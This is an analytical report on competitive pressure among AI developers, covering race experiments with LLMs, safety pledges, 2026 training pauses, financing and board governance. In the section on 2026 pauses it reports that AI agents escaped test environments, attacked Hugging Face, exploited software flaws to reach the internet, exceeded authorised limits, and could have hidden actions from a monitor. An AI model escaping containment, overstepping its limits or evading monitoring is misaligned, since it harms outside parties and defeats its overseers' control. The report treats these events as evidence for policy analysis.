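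People also varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven typical patterns of play and found human examples of all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is closer to the theoretical prediction than the volunteers' choices were. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but it was of little use for predicting GPT-5.4-nano's choices, even though that model chose Unsafe about as often as people did.

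Changing the models' instructions to describe the company's executive as very bold instead of very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A volunteer's own measured taste for risk made almost no difference.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. Most formal race models predict that more competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither rate rose steadily with group size. This is a weak test, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

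A player's position in these larger races also had mixed effects. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, but when the instructions described a bold executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because players who had already chosen Unsafe often had taken the lead by doing so.

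Some models may be unable to follow the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. An Unsafe choice by such a model may be an arithmetic error rather than a strategic decision.

### From a game to a company

The experiment had no comparison group of volunteers developing without a rival, so it cannot show how much competition itself adds to risk-taking. It also left out the hazard externality, because a setback cost the winner their own earnings and harmed nobody else.

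Companies make decisions under very different conditions from the volunteers. Their executives answer to directors, investors and staff, and they can talk to rivals, sign agreements or ask for regulation. They may spend months on a choice, while a volunteer had two minutes and a prize of £2. They rarely know exactly how far ahead a rival is, but the volunteers saw this on their screens every round. Gemini's high rate of Unsafe play is no evidence of how Google's managers would behave.

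The experiments suggest checking the companies' record for signs that one developer's caution or haste changes what the others do.

### Safety pledges with exceptions for rivals

Many specialists expect companies to race. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, ranked among the five most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as usual. These figures measure expert opinion, so companies' actual behavior is better evidence.

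AI developers mostly set the rules that limit their own speed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document setting out how a company will manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary, so a company can rewrite them.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had added a related clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must announce the change publicly.

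Both provisions make a company's caution depend on what its rivals do, much as the volunteers chose Safe more often when their opponent had chosen it. The provisions are good evidence that competition influences how companies write their rules, but weaker evidence about how fast companies develop AI, since a company that reserves the right to go faster may never do so.

### What the companies paused in 2026

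The same two companies also stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after their AI systems got out of control. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns from a vast dataset. Reinforcement learning comes later and improves the model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

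| Developer and start | What it stopped | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for models due for release, and its largest planned training run | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests and its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Work on security and alignment | Several weeks |
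| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Stronger safeguards, with no incident behind the decision | At least six weeks |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported OpenAI's first pause on 18 August and a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI later gave the dates in its account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its summer measures in a post on 31 August.

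The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It also blocked internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

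The repairs may not have been complete. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and reported their findings on 22 October. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

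OpenAI also held back a finished model. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by late November. The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI's sales and standing somewhat, but it kept the company's newest model off the market for only weeks.

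A model in which developers weigh the danger to themselves fits these events better than one in which they always go as fast as they can. Escaping agents expose OpenAI to lawsuits, angry customers and official investigations, so it has reason to stop and repair its systems even if no rival pauses. Its two training pauses were short and ended once it judged its defences adequate, so they are poor evidence that a developer would hold back for the sake of people outside the company.

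### *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the replies

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay and promised to accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had independently delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

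*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) discussed "pacing the frontier" in August, before the essay was published. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed in July that an industry body test frontier models, and other AI leaders had endorsed the proposal. Employees of frontier developers also published an open letter on pacing.

In a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei conceded would make up for part of the delay.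 He said Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

He also announced a smaller restriction. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. He wants the law to require a longer wait from every frontier developer, because he does not believe they will all take such steps voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through principles for legislation that also include mandatory testing and limits on speed.

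Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours, suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Limits on a future system would not by themselves slow the training of today's models.

### Did rivals slow down too?

For a few weeks in August, it looked as if people and companies might behave as the race models predict. Siegler compared the AI frontier to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, although the AI companies had no formal agreement.

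New product releases soon resumed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's second pause, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models in November. These launches do not show whether the companies behaved as the race models predict, because a company finishes most of a model's training well before its release. A rival could have slowed its training in September without any visible effect on its November launch.

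There is better evidence about Anthropic itself. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks from mid-August analysing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

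Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of these conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. His statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), also acknowledged that Anthropic redacted a lot of the report, which makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

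METR's data end in late October, so they do not cover the pretraining delay, but they give a sense of its scale. At double its earlier pace, Anthropic would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it did before, even if it made no progress for six weeks of that year.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises a more basic objection, that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see pretraining begin. The company had also already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October. The author still believes that something moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back another model, Mythos, from February to June. That would be a larger sacrifice than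 the six-week delay, but this claim also rests on the company's word.

This secrecy matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can respond to a slowdown only if they can see it. As a possible remedy, OpenAI published in November how the perplexity of its pretrained models had changed over time, and proposed that other developers do the same so that everyone could track the pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining. A developer could keep the perplexity of its pretrained models steady, or postpone pretraining as Anthropic has done, and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

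## How do computing costs and investors press on developers?

A developer that slows its research still has to pay for its computers. Anthropic's case is the best documented, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public.

Data centres take years to build, so Anthropic books capacity long before it knows how much customers will buy. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts its commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and some payments as late as 2045. Anthropic owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use, and many can leave at short notice, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Some of Anthropic's own contracts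 are easier to end. It agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after early 2027, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

Waiting to book compute is expensive too. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on a $2 billion charge for matching donations and $5 billion of compute rented on short contracts, which cost far more than long ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A developer that expects to grow therefore has good reason to commit early, even though doing so makes it harder to slow down later.

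To cover these bills, a developer needs a model that customers prefer to its rivals'. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Many customers move to Anthropic's newest model when it comes out, so a late release wouldn't necessarily lose the company all of that revenue. But customers have plenty of alternatives. The research group Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

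OpenAI's autumn sales are better evidence. They surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled. At the end of November, its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion, nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 over safety concerns, so caution may explain part of the shortfall.

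Slower growth makes it harder to raise money. OpenAI has cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation. By early December, it had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted, according to a report by The Information cited in NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). On 3 December, Greg Brockman told staff in a memo that OpenAI would become a public company and face closer scrutiny of its business results. He wrote that most projects should aim to deliver within about six months. Such a deadline favours products that sell soon over slow research, including much safety work.

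### What the developers earn and spend

The figures vary a lot in reliability. OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through a leak to the writer Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The Google and Meta figures below come from the companies' annual accounts.

| Developer | Measure | Amount | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
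| Anthropic | Annualised revenue, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Company-stated |
| OpenAI | Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Audited, but leaked |
| OpenAI | Operating loss, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Audited, but leaked |
| OpenAI | Revenue, July–September 2026 | About $10 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue, end of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | Company-stated |
| OpenAI | Cash use, 2026 | $45 billion | Press report of a projection |
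| OpenAI | Cash use, 2027 | $40 billion | Press report of a projection |
| Google (Alphabet) | Revenue, 2025 | About $403 billion | Audited |
| Google (Alphabet) | Capital spending, 2025 | About $91 billion | Audited |
| Meta | Revenue, 2025 | About $201 billion | Audited |
| Meta | Capital spending, 2025 | About $70 billion | Audited |

Alphabet told investors in early 2026 to expect its capital spending to roughly double that year, and Meta also announced a steep increase. Both can pay for much of it from advertising, so a late model would disappoint shareholders without threatening either company's survival. Anthropic, by contrast, earns nearly all its revenue from AI. SpaceXAI's finances are harder to judge because it belongs to SpaceX, whose investors also fund rockets and satellites. SpaceX has arranged a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers,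 according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which makes its finances look far worse than they are. About $94.3 billion of the loss is an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can turn into shares, became more valuable as the company did. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. OpenAI says it held more than $130 billion on the same date, but it is spending its money much faster.

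### Where the share offerings stand

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, raising $81.3 billion for itself and some existing shareholders. This was the largest initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, in history, passing the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. The price valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, including shares it may still have to issue, according to The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Existing shares alone were worth about $1.1 trillion. The share price fell below $83 at one point, but by 3 December it was 45 percent above that level.

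OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round. It plans to list in 2027 but has not set a date.

### An illustrative six-month delay

Suppose a developer has annualised revenue of $80 billion and owes $70 billion a year for compute, roughly Anthropic's position. Its revenue would have grown by 5 percent a month if its next model had arrived on time, but the model is six months late. These invented scenarios ignore staff and other costs.

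Monthly revenue starts at $80 billion ÷ 12, or $6.67 billion. At 5 percent growth, the next six months bring in

6.67 × (1.05 + 1.05² + … + 1.05⁶) = $47.6 billion.

The compute bill for the same six months is $35 billion in every case.

| What happens to revenue | Six-month revenue | Left after compute | Cost of the delay | Annualised revenue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on time, 5% monthly growth | $47.6bn | $12.6bn | – | $107bn |
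| Model late, 2.5% monthly growth | $43.6bn | $8.6bn | $4bn | $93bn |
| Model late, no growth | $40.0bn | $5.0bn | $8bn | $80bn |
| Model late, 5% monthly decline | $33.6bn | –$1.4bn | $14bn | $59bn |

The estimate depends most on how much faster revenue would grow with the new model than without it. If the model would have brought 10 percent growth a month, six months without growth would cost about $17 billion instead of $8 billion. Even 10 percent may be low for a developer that is doing well. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026).

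The developer owes the compute bill whether or not it delays, so the size of the bill does not change the cost of the delay. Raising the bill from $70 billion to $90 billion a year would take $10 billion from every row, including the first. But the size of the bill determines whether the developer can afford to wait.

The loss in market value would be much larger than the loss in cash. If investors valued the developer at 20 times annualised revenue, which is between the recent multiples for Anthropic and OpenAI, it would be worth about $1.6 trillion after six months without growth, instead of $2.1 trillion. It could still raise $20 billion by selling 1.25 percent of itself instead of 0.9 percent, if investors were willing to buy. But its founders and staff would be much poorer on paper, which gives them a personal reason to avoid delay.

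Two things could reduce the money a developer loses by waiting. If it is short of capacity, it could use its idle training chips to serve customers, and so rent less at short notice. Customers would also have less reason to leave if every rival's model were late too, so a rule that delayed every developer would cost each one less than the same delay would cost it alone.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

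Much of the money that developers spend on compute comes from their compute suppliers. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy from the supplier. The supplier reports higher sales, and its stake in the customer may rise in value as the customer grows.

Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to business partners alongside its public offering. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC, according to RTTNews's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share* (2026). All sell computing capacity, chips or chip manufacturing. In 2025, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders.

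A new company, financed by banks and the investment firm Blackstone, will buy $63 billion of Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover part of the lenders' loss, up to about $43 billion. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), Anthropic can also pay some of its lease bills by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at a 15 percent discount. Slow growth would therefore raise Anthropic's borrowing costs when it had less income to pay them.

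Because these partners hold non-voting shares, their influence comes through contracts. Google and AMD tie part of their funding to leases or the installation of their equipment, so Anthropic has to keep expanding on their hardware to receive all the money. Anthropic says raising money from the public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funders.

Circular financing can still pay for something useful. Anthropic's customers spent $17 billion in one quarter, far more than partners exchanging money could explain. But a fall in demand would hit everyone at once. The International Monetary Fund has warned of a "triple whammy", in which share prices fall, borrowers struggle to repay debts and suppliers lose expected sales.

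### Who cannot afford the frontier

Anthropic spent about $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. The US National Science Foundation receives roughly that much in a whole year to support research in nearly every field. Universities can study frontier models and train small ones, but none could pay for a comparable training programme. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024.

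Smaller firms also struggle to get chips. According to Financial Express, Anthropic, one of the richest start-ups ever, warns in its prospectus that it must compete for compute with companies that have far more money and often own data centres or design chips. Most countries are even further behind. University of Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Downloadable models let the others use AI that is close to the frontier, but these countries have little say in what developers build next or how quickly.

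The few investors who can invest billions gain influence over developers. They include the state funds of the Gulf monarchies, which invest oil and gas income. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now called SpaceXAI). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, reportedly backed the purchase of a stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

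### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025, WIRED published a leaked message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024, and Amodei had argued publicly that democracies should stay ahead of autocracies in AI.

He admitted in the message that the investment would probably enrich dictators, and said he was not happy about it. But he thought the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

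Amodei still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf, because an authoritarian government could seize them or use them for its own ends, but Anthropic would accept investors who wanted only a financial return. He recognised that even these investors could gain soft power, since a company hoping for their money in the next funding round might hesitate to offend them.

He also argued that a company can, without contradiction, want a rule against something for everyone, yet reluctantly do it if no such rule exists and its rivals go ahead. The race models apply the same reasoning to speed. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's funding round two months later, and MGX helped lead another in February 2026. Anthropic gave up a restriction it had set itself because it believed it needed the capital to keep up. The memo does not show that Gulf investors changed any decision about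 safety or speed, and Anthropic might have found the money elsewhere at a higher price.

### Does caution ever pay?

Accidents also cost developers money. Anthropic suspended some of its testing and training after its models broke into outside systems during tests. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, formally demanded information about the safety and security of Anthropic's products. Anthropic warns investors that mishandling safety could damage its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

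Investors have tolerated at least one short delay. Anthropic disclosed its postponed training run in the prospectus, and investors still reportedly ordered nearly seven times as many shares as it offered. Three days after Amodei publicly confirmed the delay on 30 November, the shares were well above their offer price. Other news, such as OpenAI's weak sales, also affects the share price. Investors can also accept a delay of several weeks much more easily than one of six months.

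Customers consider more than price when they choose a model. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, downloadable models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Businesses may be paying for reliability, though the figures would look the same if they were paying for greater capability.

Some safety measures reduce income. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, so stricter enforcement would reduce its sales. It also told investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, though its prospectus disclosed the postponed training run.

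Financial pressure therefore gives developers much more reason to prevent accidents that would embarrass them or drive away customers than to prevent harm that would fall mainly on other people.

### Would the government rescue a failing developer?

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop", or guarantee, to help finance AI chips. She withdrew the remark within hours and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. But he supported public help for building chip factories in the United States.

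David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major developers and that others would take the place of any that failed. A rival could also buy a bankrupt developer's data centres and models.

People who expect a government rescue doubt that officials could do nothing if many companies were in trouble at once. OpenAI has about $750 billion in computing commitments and Anthropic more than $900 billion, and their suppliers rely on that money. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warns that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. According to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, reports that OpenAI had missed targets contributed to a sell-off in which South Korea's main share index fell 5.2 percent in a day. Officials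 might also fear losing ground to China.

A government can rescue a company without protecting all of its investors. When the US government saved General Motors in 2009, the factories kept running but the old shareholders lost almost everything. Guaranteeing an AI developer's debts in advance would speed up AI more than a later rescue, because lenders would charge lower interest and the developer could commit to more compute.

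Lenders do not seem to be counting on the government to repay them. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated just below investment grade and that its riskier debt yields around 8.5 percent, far more than lenders would demand if they were sure it would.

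## Whom do the boards of AI companies answer to?

Lenders, suppliers and customers can make a slowdown expensive, but a company's directors decide whether to slow down anyway. They hire and dismiss the chief executive, and they can order the company to stop training a model. Whether they would give that order depends on what the law requires of them and, even more, on who can appoint, remove or sue them.

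### What directors owe

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. Delaware law requires directors to gather the relevant facts before deciding (the duty of care) and to put the company's interests before their own (the duty of loyalty). Judges will almost never overturn a board's decision if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had nothing personal to gain. This deference applies whether the board delays a model for safety's sake or rushes one out.

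Directors must also watch for serious risks. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company whose payments to doctors had led to criminal charges. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system that reports such risks to them, or if they deliberately ignore its warnings. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, the most important risk in its business. By analogy, an AI developer's directors could be held liable if they never asked whether its agents could break out of their test environments.

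Caremark claims seldom succeed because shareholders must prove bad faith. Most concern broken laws rather than risky strategies. Shareholders bring them on the company's behalf to recover the company's losses, so harm to outsiders counts only if it costs the company money, for example in fines. The Caremark duty gives directors a reason to monitor danger, but it does little to reduce the hazard externality.

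Directors of a public benefit corporation must also balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law does not specify how much weight each should get. A decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the company. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough.

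Anthropic conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 account of its governance, that public benefit status lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. By default, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to change who can elect and remove them.

### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

Under OpenAI's original design, a non-profit board controlled the business. Investors had no vote on its members, and the independent directors owned no shares. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

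Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it had committed about $13 billion to the company, supplied its computers and had rights to its technology. It could therefore continue OpenAI's work if it hired the staff. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who would join him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees were threatening to leave unless the board resigned. By 22 November the directors had agreed to Altman's return. Three of the four who had voted against him left the board.

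The employees also had money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. But many employees admired him or thought the directors had explained themselves badly, so the sale probably doesn't account for the whole revolt.

The evidence is mixed on whether the dispute was about safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misinformed it about OpenAI's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded by citing the firm's conclusions.

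The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but his dismissal lasted five days. Because they never ordered a slowdown, their defeat is evidence only about whether a board can replace a popular chief executive when the staff and the main supplier object.

### The foundation's powers after October 2025

Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan because she represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After she and California's attorney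 general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI left control of its new public benefit corporation with the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

OpenAI's foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, under a memorandum that OpenAI signed (California Attorney General, 2025). The foundation must also approve any change to the company's mission or any sale of the company.

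On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is much stricter than the usual duty to balance the two. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of the company's directors.

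These powers have limits. Only two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, have to stay off the company's board, so most of the directors supervising the company can also sit on its board. The memorandum mentions halting releases but not training, though the committee can require other "mitigation measures" and might argue that a training pause is one of them. A ban on releases would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during internal testing.

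Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). It considered the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

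If the foundation's directors neglected the mission, the attorneys general could go to court. California is also entitled to 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to give up control. But both state attorneys general have many other duties, and neither has promised to question the timing of a model's release.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued in 2024 to enforce its original mission. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He wanted well over $100 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

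OpenAI replied that Musk's donations had come without conditions and that it had needed the new structure to compete with Google DeepMind. Its lawyers said Musk had proposed a for-profit company himself, provided he controlled it. They called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor, since Musk had founded xAI, a rival AI company, in 2023.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The judge accepted the verdict. Because the claims were too late, the jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) explains. Musk announced an appeal but had not filed it by mid-August, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). He was waiting for the judge to decide whether he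 could appeal before the rest of the case ended.

The rest of the case concerns competition and will not establish what the foundation's directors owe the public. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by making exclusive deals for technology and compute and by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding competitors. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because AI companies compete so fiercely. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition, which Musk and xAI deny, and the court has appointed a mediator.

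### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's shareholders vote, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors. The Trust is designed to have five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. It holds a special share that earns no profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in 2026, and Anthropic announced that his appointment gave Trust-appointed directors a majority of the seven seats.

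NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. To force a slowdown, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had appointed to order one, or replace them with directors who would. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. It gave the Trust longer-range responsibilities, such as ensuring that managers evaluate models for catastrophic risks instead of putting being first in the market above everything else. The trustees have never publicly ordered a delay.

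The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a company called Founder LLC, which lets them elect the directors whom the Trust does not. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use this power, according to Financial Express. Selling more shares to the public does not dilute their share of the votes.

Sources disagree about how secure Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is against the founders and other shareholders. Anthropic's original design included a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a way to correct the experiment if it went wrong. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who had advised the company on the arrangement, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes their explanation that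 the failsafe protects stockholders from the trustees' actions as a reason for doubt. By contrast, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* interprets an earlier version of the charter as protecting the Trust's powers as long as it keeps its special share.

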